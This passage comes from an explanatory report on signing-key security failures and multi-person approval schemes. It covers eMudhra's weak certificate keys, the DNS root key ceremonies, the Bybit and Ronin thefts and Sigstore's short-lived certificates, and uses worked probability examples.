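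The exposed programs are often the more valuable targets. Helme cites installers that download a script over a secure connection and run it without further checks. An attacker who intercepted that connection and presented a forged certificate could run their own code on the machine. Automated build systems download software in much the same way, and they hold cloud passwords and signing keys. AI gateways written in Python, such as LiteLLM, are also among the exposed programs.

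### Go's emergency release

Many servers and network tools are written in Go, a programming language from Google. On Windows and macOS, a Go program relies on the operating system to check whether a certificate is valid. Linux has no uniform service for this, so Go uses its own code there. The Go team's *Our Response To The eMudhra Key Disclosure Incident* explains why the team decided to build a block into the language.

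An outside researcher alerted the Go team at 11:45 Pacific time on 19 October, and Mozilla did the same 45 minutes later. By 14:00 the team had a patch that rejected any certificate issued under the eight CAs. The researcher supplied certificates signed with the recovered keys, so the team could test the patch properly. The new versions, 1.27.3 and 1.26.10, came out at 19:13, about seven and a half hours after the first alert. Go's security releases normally take several days and include advance notice. Because the team expected the private keys to be public within hours, it used its "URGENT" track, which skips the notice and had not been used before.

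The release protected only newly built programs. A Go program contains its own checking code, so a server built the week before stays exposed until its developers rebuild and reinstall it, which shenetworks advises them to do.

The browsers' blocks gave a public hint about the weakness two days before the maintainers of other software were officially told. Browsers' block lists are public, and the Go team reports that several researchers saw the eight new entries on Mozilla's list and began to investigate. An attacker could have done the same. Browser users were already the best protected, and no website certificate from these CAs had ever appeared in the public logs that Chrome requires. Blocking at once was still right, since those logs only detect forgeries, but telling the Go and Python maintainers the same evening would have shortened the dangerous interval.

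Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported that, as of 21 October, there was no evidence that anyone had misused the keys. This is fairly reassuring for browsers but much less so for other programs, such as curl, which could have accepted a forged certificate that was never in a log. The logs also cover only website certificates, so they can't show whether the two keys for signing software were misused.

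### Protection from theft, and two things it leaves out

No account of the incident describes anyone extracting a key from an HSM. The devices may have resisted theft as they were certified to do, but an attacker could still calculate the keys from the public certificates.

An HSM doesn't establish that the key inside it is the right one. A simple rule that refuses any P-384 private key below 2²⁵⁶ could have caught this fault. It would reject a properly random key only once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, which will never happen in practice. The HSM is also the best place for this test because it has access to the private key, while an outsider has to search for it and can't try anywhere near 2²⁵⁶ values. But the rule would miss a large but predictable key, such as one from a faulty random generator.

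Comparing fingerprints would also have caught the mix-up. A fingerprint is a hash of the public key. If the operators record it when the device creates the key, they can check it against the key in the certificate request, the finished certificate and the cross-signed one. shenetworks recommends selecting keys only by fingerprint, because two keys can have the same label but in practice never the same fingerprint. Comparing fingerprints would not detect a key that was weak from the start, so a CA needs both checks.

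An HSM also doesn't check whether a signing request is legitimate, as the DigiNotar break-in showed. At eMudhra there was no intruder, but the root key signed eight certificates it should never have signed, because the requests were in proper form. An HSM that signs for an AI agent has the same limitation.

Adding people and organisations did not help, because they all relied on the same materials. The participants in the ceremony all followed the same flawed script. Sectigo signed requests from eMudhra that already contained the weak keys, so its signature was not an independent check. Sectigo could have found the keys by trying every number up to 255, as anyone could, but apparently nobody thought to test a CA's key that way.

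### The audits, and eMudhra's exit

Browsers require the CAs they trust to pass an outside audit every year. The weak keys existed for 535 days before Wayne's report, so at least one audit should have fallen within that time. An auditor who checked that the HSM was certified, the script was approved and the witnesses were present could have found nothing wrong. Testing the keys would be more useful, and it requires only the public certificates and a free program.

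Browser makers were also unhappy with how eMudhra answered their questions. The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) summarises the exchange. eMudhra defended its handling of the incident as diligent. Chrome replied that public scrutiny was no excuse for delay, and Mozilla shared its concerns. eMudhra later apologised for the flaw and promised an independent review. On 25 October, the incident record, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), still showed open requests for information.

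eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October, five days after Wayne's report, that its board had decided to withdraw from the global business in website certificates. By its own estimate, customers have about 30,000 certificates to replace. It had been one of the few Indian companies with a root that the major browsers trusted, as Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, points out. The Indian government ordered an investigation, and by 30 October eMudhra had appointed the accounting firm KPMG as outside reviewer (webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026)).

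iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more CAs have since been revoked, in addition to the first eight, and that Microsoft has decided to withdraw its trust.

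## The DNS root key: one authority guarded by many people

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security system has a single signing key at the top. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, keeps this key in two guarded buildings and normally uses it four times a year, on camera and in front of outside witnesses. At least seven people must cooperate to reach and activate it. In October 2026 ICANN replaced the key, for only the second time since 2010.

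### Why there is one key, and what a thief could forge

To find the address for a domain name, a program queries a resolver, a server that does the lookup. The resolver starts from the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .jp, and works downwards. The original DNS had no signatures, so anyone who could tamper with an answer could send users to a fake server. The DNSSEC extension adds signatures. A resolver uses the root's key to verify the key of .com, and the key of .com to verify the key of example.com, so it needs only one trust anchor, the public half of the root key. Ondřej Filip recounts in a talk on the root key ceremonies that many top-level domains signed their records before the root was signed, so resolvers had to find those keys through a temporary directory.

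Two organisations share the signing. IANA, the function of ICANN that manages the root, holds the root key (officially the key signing key, or KSK) and uses it only to sign the list of keys that are valid for the root zone. Verisign, a US company, holds a working key on that list and uses it to sign the zone itself. The root key can therefore stay offline for months at a time.

A thief with the root key could sign a false list containing a working key of their own. They could use that key to vouch for a false .com key, then use the false .com key to sign a false address for a bank. The same method would work for any name, and every resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures would accept the result. The thief would still have to get the false answers to the victims. The bank's website certificate would be another obstacle, although CAs often check who controls a name by looking it up in the DNS.

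### Two buildings and 21 outsiders

The two facilities are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. According to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), each has its own seven "crypto officers", and another seven "recovery key share holders" serve both sites, for a total of 21 people. They come from the internet's technical community, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to be independent of ICANN, PTI (the affiliate that carries out IANA's work) and Verisign.

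The cards that activate the HSM stay at the facility, in safe-deposit boxes inside a safe, and each officer keeps the key to one box. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the box opens only with that key and a second one held by the ceremony administrator, a member of staff. The cards' PIN provides no real protection, because IANA's policy sets it to 11223344 on every card and publishes it.

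IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes three successive barriers. The administrator and an internal witness, both staff members, must enter the safe room together. One safe holds the HSMs and another holds the officers' boxes, and a different controller knows the combination to each. Three of the site's seven officers must then be present to activate the HSM. The whole process requires seven people in four roles.

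The recovery holders are needed only if ICANN has to rebuild the system from its encrypted backups. Each of the seven holders keeps a share of the decryption key in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and five shares are enough to decrypt the backups. Once a year, each holder has to prove that they still have their share.

### One afternoon in El Segundo

On 12 August 2026 the officers met in El Segundo to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year, including the switch to the new root key. The work had begun earlier. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys to be signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. IANA's staff compute a hash of the file and confirm it with Verisign by a separate route, such as a phone call. The procedure on the day is then:

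1. The administrator and the internal witness enter the safe room with the controllers, who open the safes.
2. The officers open their boxes and take out their credentials, which are in tamper-evident packaging.
3. Three credentials go into the HSM, one at a time, and activate it.
4. Staff load Verisign's file from a portable drive. Either the signing computer checks that the file follows from the previous quarter's, or a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the hash.
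5. The HSM signs, staff copy the result to a portable drive, and they deactivate the HSM.

*Signing the root in public* (APNIC, 2025), written by a community representative who takes part in the ceremonies, reports that the HSMs never connect to a network. The officers must stay while the HSM is active, so keys cannot be left always active, as DigiNotar's were.

Each ceremony produces signatures for one quarter, or about 90 days. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a list of keys for each one. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and Verisign publishes the lists in turn. If ICANN became unable to sign, the signatures would run out and resolvers that check them would start to reject answers from the whole signed DNS. IANA therefore has to schedule each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves time for another attempt if the first fails.

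The August ceremony also had to prepare for failure, because nobody can quickly switch the root key back on if something goes wrong. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four signing runs: one to go ahead with the switch, one to postpone it and two to back out. Their logs are timestamped from 22:01 to 22:17 UTC, two hours after the advertised start. Signing took up a small part of the afternoon, and participants also destroyed two old HSMs.

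An approval service that signs an AI agent's payments all day could not gather seven people for each signature. It could, as the DNS root does, keep one key offline and use it every few months to renew the authority of a working key that signs the payments.

### Three ways to require several people

IANA uses one method to activate the HSM and another for recovery. The root key does not use threshold signatures, a third method.

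In one design, the officers hold cards that unlock an HSM containing the complete key. The HSM works only after three valid credentials are presented. This design is simple and suits any kind of signature. But only the device enforces the three-person rule, so someone who found a flaw in its software, or a manufacturer who had built in a back door, could use the key without any officers. The officers also approve only the activation, so they have to trust the attached computer to submit the right file.

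**A key split into shares.** The standard method is Adi Shamir's, from 1979. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who splits the secret picks a random number, say 71, and calculates

share(x) = 42 + 71x (mod 97),

where "mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The shares for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 16, 87 and 61. They lie on a straight line, in this remainder arithmetic, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 can find the slope, 87 − 16 = 71, and step back from the first share: 16 − 71 = −55, which is 42 mod 97. Holder 1 alone learns nothing, because each possible secret from 0 to 96 fits a share of 16 with exactly one slope. To require five holders instead of two, the splitter uses a curve with four random coefficients, since five points determine it and four do not.

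Shamir's scheme protects the secret only while it is in pieces. A compromised machine could copy the whole secret when it is created or when the holders reassemble it. IANA limits this risk by generating and reassembling the recovery key inside an HSM. A thief who obtained the key would still need one of the encrypted backups, which are in the safes.

**Threshold signatures.** Here the holders never reassemble the key. Each one calculates part of the signature with their own share, and anyone can combine the parts. RSA, the method of the present root key, allows a small example. To sign a message m, the signer computes mᵈ mod N, where d is the private key. Take N = 33, d = 7 and m = 2. The signature is 2⁷ = 128, or 29 mod 33. Now give one holder the number 3 and another the number 4, which add up to 7. The first computes 2³ = 8 and the second 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the parts gives 128, so the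 signature is again 29, although neither holder had the 7. Anyone can check it with the public key, 3, since 29³ leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. (A real key has hundreds of digits. Schemes in which k of n holders are enough need a more complicated division.)

Splitting a key among several holders still leaves a weakness if one machine generated it, because that machine had the whole key. The better schemes therefore have the holders generate their shares jointly. Relying parties see an ordinary signature and can't tell who took part, so the scheme needs a separate record of who signed. Splitting the key also doesn't help if all the holders are looking at the same false screen, as happened in the Bybit theft of 2025.

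### The arithmetic of three out of seven

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each officer, independently of the others. The chance of compromising exactly i of the seven is

C(7, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁷⁻ⁱ,

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. This gives 69.83% for none, 25.73% for one and 4.06% for two. The remaining 0.38% is the chance of three or more, which is enough to activate the HSM.

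A higher threshold makes this harder but also makes it more likely that honest officers can't act. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance that at least five are missing, leaving fewer than three, is 0.0006%. The table gives both risks for every possible threshold.

| Officers required, out of 7 | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
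|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.00000008% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 0.00000008% | 30% |

Going from three to five cuts the first risk by a factor of about 620 and raises the second by the same factor. IANA's low threshold for the officers is reasonable because they have to travel to a ceremony twice a year for each site, and a failure to sign would eventually disrupt the whole signed DNS. ICANN can require five recovery holders because it may never need them.

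A 0.38% chance of compromise would be too high for this key if the officers were its only guards. IANA estimates that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group being able to get through all the barriers is less than one in a million. Assuming two people are eligible for each of the four staff positions gives a similar result. The chance that at least one of two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ is about 0.34 in a million. An attacker could use either site, which roughly doubles the chance. But two is only the minimum number of administrators and witnesses. If five people were eligible for each of those two jobs, the chance at a single site would rise to about 1.8 in a million, so training more staff as a precaution weakens the guarantee.

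The larger problem is the assumption that the officers' absences are independent. They live in different countries and work for different employers, yet in 2020 pandemic travel restrictions kept them all from attending in person. ICANN had to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only. Somebody has to put the credentials into the HSM by hand, so other people in the room must have done it for the absent officers. On 7 April 2020 IANA changed its policy so that it could sign further ahead if later ceremonies were in doubt. If the chance of an event that keeps all seven officers at home is 1% a year, the yearly risk of a lockout is at least 1% at any threshold.

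### The first replacement, a year late

ICANN plans to use each root key for about five years, but the first, from 2010, served for eight. Before the key could be changed, resolvers all over the world had to learn the new one. ICANN has no list of these resolvers, though some report which root keys they trust. The change was set for 11 October 2017, but ICANN postponed it because of what its *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) calls "confusing signals" from the root servers. Verisign supported the delay, arguing in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that the data gave a minimum for how much might break and that changing the key was not urgent.

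The switch took place on 11 October 2018, and four days later ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. Arends, in *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, counted fewer than ten reports of trouble from mailing lists, Twitter and operators' forums. He also listed two outages that the change may have caused, at the Irish provider eir and at Consolidated Communications in Vermont. ICANN was right to wait a year, because nobody suspected that the key had been stolen and the delay did little harm, but it could not wait like that after a theft.

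### A discarded key, and the switch of October 2026

ICANN meant to replace the key again in 2021. According to an ICANN timeline on NOG.fi, Covid kept the officers from travelling in 2020 and 2021. They generated a new key, KSK-2023, in 2023, but ICANN abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. The officers generated KSK-2024 the following year. The many people who guard the key could do nothing about the 2023 failure, because ICANN depended on a supplier's equipment.

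KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust a new root key after they have seen it for 30 days, so a brief forgery can't plant a false key. Before the switch to the new key, ICANN reported that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted it, a figure that excludes resolvers that send no reports. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, expected most people to notice nothing but warned of trouble where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

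The switch took place on 11 October 2026. On 15 October ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The known failures were scattered. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites an administrator's report that email got stuck because mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains.

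*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes how, the day after the switch, Reddit's pages loaded through the author's home ASUS router but many of their images did not. The router was running the manufacturer's latest firmware, from 31 August, which contained only the old root key, so it rejected genuine answers as forgeries. The new key had by then been public for 21 months, and a third-party version of the firmware had included it since February. Some sites still worked, so the fault looked like a problem with individual websites.

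IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can reverse the change until then. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the record of the November ceremony, again lists signatures for going ahead, waiting and backing out. But resolvers will also trust the old key until it is revoked, so a thief with a copy could still use it.

With two trusted keys, IANA can switch to the second at once in an emergency. After January there will be only one trusted key until IANA publishes another. If someone stole it, resolvers that update automatically would need 30 days to accept a replacement, and the rest would need a software update or a manual change to their settings. A spare key, already published and guarded separately, would remove most of that wait.

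The next key is due in 2027 and will use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, instead of RSA. ICANN published this plan for discussion in February 2026, before the AI companies' disclosures in December. It may have to reconsider if the disclosures affect the curve it has chosen.

### How much of it is theatre?

The ceremony is arguably partly for show. ICANN's staff write the script, run the room and operate the computer, while the officers mostly unlock boxes and watch. The boxes are in ICANN's building and the PIN is public. Four dishonest staff members (an administrator, a witness and two safe controllers) could in principle force three boxes open without any officer's help. Assuming 5% dishonesty, as IANA does, the chance that such a group exists is about one in 11,000, compared with one in 2.9 million if the group also needs three officers. The policy also requires an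 emergency procedure for when too few outsiders can attend a ceremony.

The ceremony also doesn't protect everything that relying parties depend on. A thief who stole Verisign's working key could sign false records for the root zone until that key was withdrawn, without needing access to the safes. IANA does bar anyone who helps guard one of the two keys from helping to guard the other. Relying parties also depend on the outside suppliers of the HSMs. The policy used to require devices certified to Level 4 of the older US standard, and now also allows devices that are certified to Level 3 of the newer one or still under review.

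The reply is that the ceremony is meant to be seen. A community representative argues in APNIC's article that outside witnesses help to build and maintain public trust. IANA publishes the script before the ceremony. Afterwards it publishes an annotated copy, the footage from three cameras, the computer's logs and the operating system the computer ran. Auditors also review the operation. Forced boxes, broken seals or an extra entry to the safe room should show up in these records or at the next ceremony. The records also include mistakes. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer noted that ceremony 57 was the first in two years in the role without an exception to the script.

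Openness can also prevent errors. When the officers generate a root key, someone must read its fingerprint aloud to the witnesses before staff copy the key to other HSMs, so that the witnesses can catch a mix-up like eMudhra's.

The reply is persuasive about how ICANN conducts its ceremonies, but weaker about secret use of the key outside them. Browsers require website certificates to appear in public logs, but resolvers do not require this of signatures made with the root key. Someone who secretly used the key could show a forged list to a few victims without leaving a trace in the published record.

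## The Bybit theft of 2025: when every approver is shown the same false screen

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The money was in an account that needed three approvals, and three Bybit executives gave them. All three thought they were approving a routine transfer, because hackers had altered the web page on which they read the transaction. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until October 2026, when hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance.

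Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to a North Korean group that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. North Korea routinely denies involvement in such thefts.

### How three genuine approvals emptied the account

The stolen money was in a cold wallet, an account whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public record of transactions) and releases money when enough of its owners have signed. Bybit used a contract and a website from Safe, a company whose software is free. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe the normal procedure:

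1. One approver proposes a transaction on Safe's website and signs it with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds that person's key.
2. Safe's server stores the proposal and shows it to the other approvers.
3. They read it on the same website and sign it with their own devices.
4. Once there are three signatures, anybody can submit the transaction. The contract checks the signatures and carries it out.

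The hackers broke into Safe through one of its developers, who downloaded a malicious project on 4 February, probably after being tricked into it. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with a higher level of access, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The hackers also hijacked the developer's open sessions with Amazon's cloud service, which got them past the second login step, much as stolen tokens did at LiteLLM.

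The hackers then changed the code of Safe's website. The site still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit approver clicked to sign, the page displayed the expected transfer but sent the approver's device a different request, which would give the hackers control of the wallet. After the third signature, the contract carried out that request and the hackers emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ether and some other currencies. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the hackers removed their code from Safe's website two minutes later, but that investigators found copies stored by the Chrome browser.

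Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, approved the transfer from home in Singapore. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report.

The signing arrangement had worked as designed. The contract had correctly checked three real signatures, and nobody had stolen an approver's key. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that outside researchers had found no flaw in its contracts or in the website's source code. The security company Sygnia, whose report DL News saw, found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

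### Approving a request that nobody could read

The hackers did not control the small screens on the hardware wallets, so those screens could have exposed the fraud. Zhou, who signed last, said he had not checked the transaction on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

Checking might not have helped him. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what an approver would have seen for the real request and for the false one. Both appeared as lists of technical fields, with the actual instruction as a long string of characters. The most important difference was one digit, a 1 in place of a 0, which let an outside program act with the wallet's full powers. The 1 was not a clear warning, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same digit on 14 January. The hackers had also formatted their instruction as an ordinary transfer.

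The industry calls this blind signing. Security researchers had complained about it for years, and Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* quotes one of them, Taylor Monahan, calling the attack entirely predictable. Rivas and colleagues think blind signing is so likely that designers should plan for it. Planning for it seems more useful than blaming Zhou, since an approver who can't read a request can only trust whoever describes it.

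An automated check could have caught the fraud after the first signature. The altered page sent Safe's server the harmless transaction with a signature on the harmful one, so the two did not match. The server apparently accepted the mismatch and passed the proposal to the next approver. Safe has since added the check, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects such proposals. But hackers who control the page could still get around the check by sending the server the harmful transaction and changing only what the approvers see.

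### Why more approvers would not have helped

Multi-party signing protects against a minority of approvers who are dishonest or have had their keys stolen. It does not help when every approver sees the same false request, because honest approvers will all make the same mistake. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multi-party wallets are not secure if somebody can deceive the signers.

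For the DNS root key, the chance that an attacker compromises three of seven officers came to 0.38%, if each independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. Suppose that seven approvers with the same threshold also read their requests in the same program, and that there is a 2% chance that an attacker has altered it. If a deceived approver always approves, the total risk is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038 ≈ 2.4%,

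where 0.98 is the chance that the program is sound. The shared program accounts for about 84% of this total. Requiring more approvers reduces only the rest:

| Approvers required, out of 7 | Risk if they fail independently | Risk with a 2% chance of a false screen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.37% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.02% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.00% |
| 7 | 0.00000008% | 2.00% |

Halving the chance of a false screen to 1% would cut the total risk with three approvers to about 1.4%. That is a bigger improvement than making all seven approve every request, and it adds no delay.

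The same reasoning applies to people who approve the actions of AI systems. If two overseers used the same connection, the second would not protect against the false confirmations that Ditz and colleagues describe.

### Ronin: nine keys, mostly in one company's hands

Approvers can also belong to the same organisation. In March 2022 hackers stole cryptocurrency then worth about $540 million from Ronin, a blockchain linked to the online game Axie Infinity. The money was in a "bridge", which holds funds on one blockchain while their owners use equivalent tokens on another. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, computers that each hold a signing key.

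Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. Ronin's *Back to Building* traces the fifth signature to November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, allowed it to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Hackers who deceived one Sky Mavis employee in March could therefore obtain all five signatures from inside a single company.

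If nine separate holders each had a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker would have about a 0.003% chance of getting five of them. But Sky Mavis alone could produce five signatures, so the attacker's chance was at least the 5% chance of compromising Sky Mavis, about 1,500 times higher. The forgotten permission made this worse, but the design was weak even without it, because an attacker inside Sky Mavis would have needed only one more key.

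Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals and, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, learned of the theft from a user who could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It then raised the number of validators from nine to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. More validators help only if different organisations run them and none can sign for another. Sky Mavis also decided that the rebuilt bridge would not release such large amounts unless a person was involved, which would have helped even with the old validators.

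### Remedies, and what they cost

**The device can decode the request** and display it as a sentence, such as "give control of this wallet to another program", which the approver can compare with the web page. Ethereum, the blockchain on which Bybit held its ether, has been moving towards this since the theft. NewsBTC's *Ethereum Clear Signing Push Aims To Make Wallet Approvals Safer* (2026) describes an effort to replace blind signing with prompts that users can understand. Under one standard, ERC-7730, files describe what a contract's instructions mean, and wallets use them to produce readable text (Basis Desk, *Clear Signing (ERC-7730) Explained*, 2026). Somebody has to write and check a description for each contract. The files also become a new shared component, since a false description would put false text on every device that used it.

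Safe's wallet contract can run almost any instruction, including one that replaces the contract's own code. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only plain transfers and could have used a contract that did nothing else. The false request would then have been impossible, and the devices could have shown every real request in readable form. Bybit would have had to pay to build and audit its own contract, a small expense compared with the $1.5 billion stolen.

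**Different software for different approvers.** CertiK recommends checking each request on a second device, and suggests command-line tools, which are harder to falsify than a web page. This takes training and time. Dividing approvers among several programs can increase the risk if the approval threshold is too low, so no single program should serve enough approvers to meet it. Suppose that four of the seven approvers use one program and three use another, each with its own 2% chance of being compromised. With a threshold of three, an attacker needs to alter only one program, and the total risk rises from 2.4% to 4.3%. With a threshold of five, the attacker can't succeed by altering just one, and the total risk falls to about 0.35%.

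Before signing, an approver can simulate the request on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would do. Simulating the real Bybit request would have shown control of the wallet passing to a stranger. But a simulation started from the altered page would presumably have tested the harmless version. CertiK describes a similar attack on Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which the company lost about $50 million. The hackers had compromised several developers' devices, and the simulations showed nothing wrong. The simulation therefore has to run on a separate machine and use the exact data that reached the signing device.

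A simple cap on transfer amounts would not have stopped the request that Bybit's executives signed, because its stated transfer amount was zero. The hackers made the large withdrawals afterwards using their own code, which would have ignored any cap in the old contract. A useful rule has to cover changes to the wallet as well as payments. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies, such as a list of permitted destinations. The Bybit hackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, so the service could have blocked it only if the contract also required the service's signature. A legitimate payment to a new destination would then have to wait until somebody updated the list.

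A day's wait before any change to the wallet took effect would have given Bybit time to cancel it, if somebody had been watching the blockchain with independent software. Delays cause little trouble for scheduled transfers between a company's own wallets, but they are much harder to impose on hot wallets, the online accounts from which an exchange pays customers who expect their money at once.

### What Bybit changed, and what happened at Binance

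Bybit had some warning that it should replace Safe. Zhou told The New York Times that three or four months before the theft, his team had noticed that Safe did not work properly with another of Bybit's security systems. "We should have upgraded and moved away from Safe," he said, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which sells a competing product, thought Safe's tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges with billions in deposits.

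By June 2025 Bybit was less critical of its own security. Its press release *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) asserts that the exchange had followed the industry's best practices at the time. It lists nine security audits and more than 50 new measures, including hardware security modules and multi-party computation, the technique behind threshold signatures. Both mainly protect keys, which the hackers had not needed to steal. The most relevant change is that security experts now supervise each authorisation from start to finish. Its value depends on whether they read the request on a separate system, which the press release does not mention.

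In the Binance theft of 29 October 2026, the hackers used credentials stolen from the company's developers to give orders to the internal service that signs transactions, so they did not need to mislead an approver. Reuters' *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) quotes Joshua Chu, a Hong Kong lawyer, who suggested that they may have hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money, without stealing the vault's key. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal AI tool helped the hackers take over two wallet developers' systems on 20 October, but does not explain how. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

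Limits and delays might have saved Binance a great deal of money. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers took almost $400 million in the first transactions, which alerted the company. They took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin while it was investigating, and about 50 more transactions followed. An automatic stop after the first few hundred million would have kept most of the money from leaving, though it would also delay some withdrawals on unusually busy days. Binance also lost time because it had no procedure for revoking the hackers' access and had to devise one during the attack.

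## Sigstore: ten-minute certificates for software and AI models

Sigstore is a free, open-source system for signing software and AI models without keeping a signing key. A developer logs in, receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes, signs a file and discards the key, so an intruder who breaks in an hour later has no key to steal. But the time limit works only if the programs that check signatures enforce it. In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found a way to keep signing with an expired certificate indefinitely.

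### Replacing a key with an account

ICANN guards its root key with safes, cameras and 21 outsiders, while a volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings has only a laptop. To sign releases in the traditional way, the volunteer creates a key pair, publishes the public key and protects the private key for as long as they run the project. If the private key is stolen, they have to notice the theft and then tell every user. Users also have to find out which public key really belongs to the developer.

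Sigstore relies on an account that the developer already has. A Sigstore signature is evidence that someone who was logged in as, say, alice@example.com signed a file at a certain time. The account can also belong to an automated build workflow, which is how many projects now sign their releases.

Suppose Alice is releasing a new version of her library. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and its page *Timestamps* describe the procedure, which her signing program carries out for her:

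1. Alice logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which returns a signed identity token.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys in the computer's memory.
3. It sends the token, the public key and a test signature to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. The test signature is meant to prove that the program has the private key.
4. Fulcio checks the token and the test signature, records the certificate in a public log and sends it back. The certificate binds Alice's email address to the new public key for ten minutes.
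5. The program signs the file. A timestamp authority, a service that signs statements of the time, confirms when the signature existed.
6. The program uploads the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a separate public log, and discards the private key.

Bob may download the library a year later, after the certificate has expired, so his program has to confirm that the certificate was valid when Alice signed. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and logged it, that the certificate names somebody Bob allows to sign this library, and that the signature matches the file. It also checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime and that the signature is in Rekor.

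A thief who copied a ten-minute key at a random moment could use it for five minutes on average, by the same arithmetic as for Microsoft's keys. Stealing Alice's account is much more useful, because the thief can then request a new certificate whenever they want.

An attacker who controls a project's build workflow has the same advantage. In December 2024 attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library. The project's own release workflow built the first batch and gave it valid Sigstore-signed records of its origin (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and it had no such records. This difference helped investigators work out how each release had been published, but it did not protect users who had installed the first batch.

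### The parties at the centre

Sigstore spares developers the work of guarding keys by giving that work to a few central services. Sigstore's *Threat Model* works out what an attacker could do with each of them:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's account | Sign anything that the account may sign | Two-step login; the owner watches the logs |
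| An identity provider | Sign as any of its users | Careful choice of providers; the logs |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anybody's name | The certificate log; the root key holders can withdraw trust |
| Rekor | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a genuine one exists | Outside monitors; a separate timestamp authority |
| The root keys | Replace Fulcio, Rekor and the certificate log | Offline keys with five holders, three of whom must sign |

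Fulcio does not search its own log for suspicious certificates, so Alice has to check the log for certificates in her name that she never requested. Sigstore provides a free program that does this.

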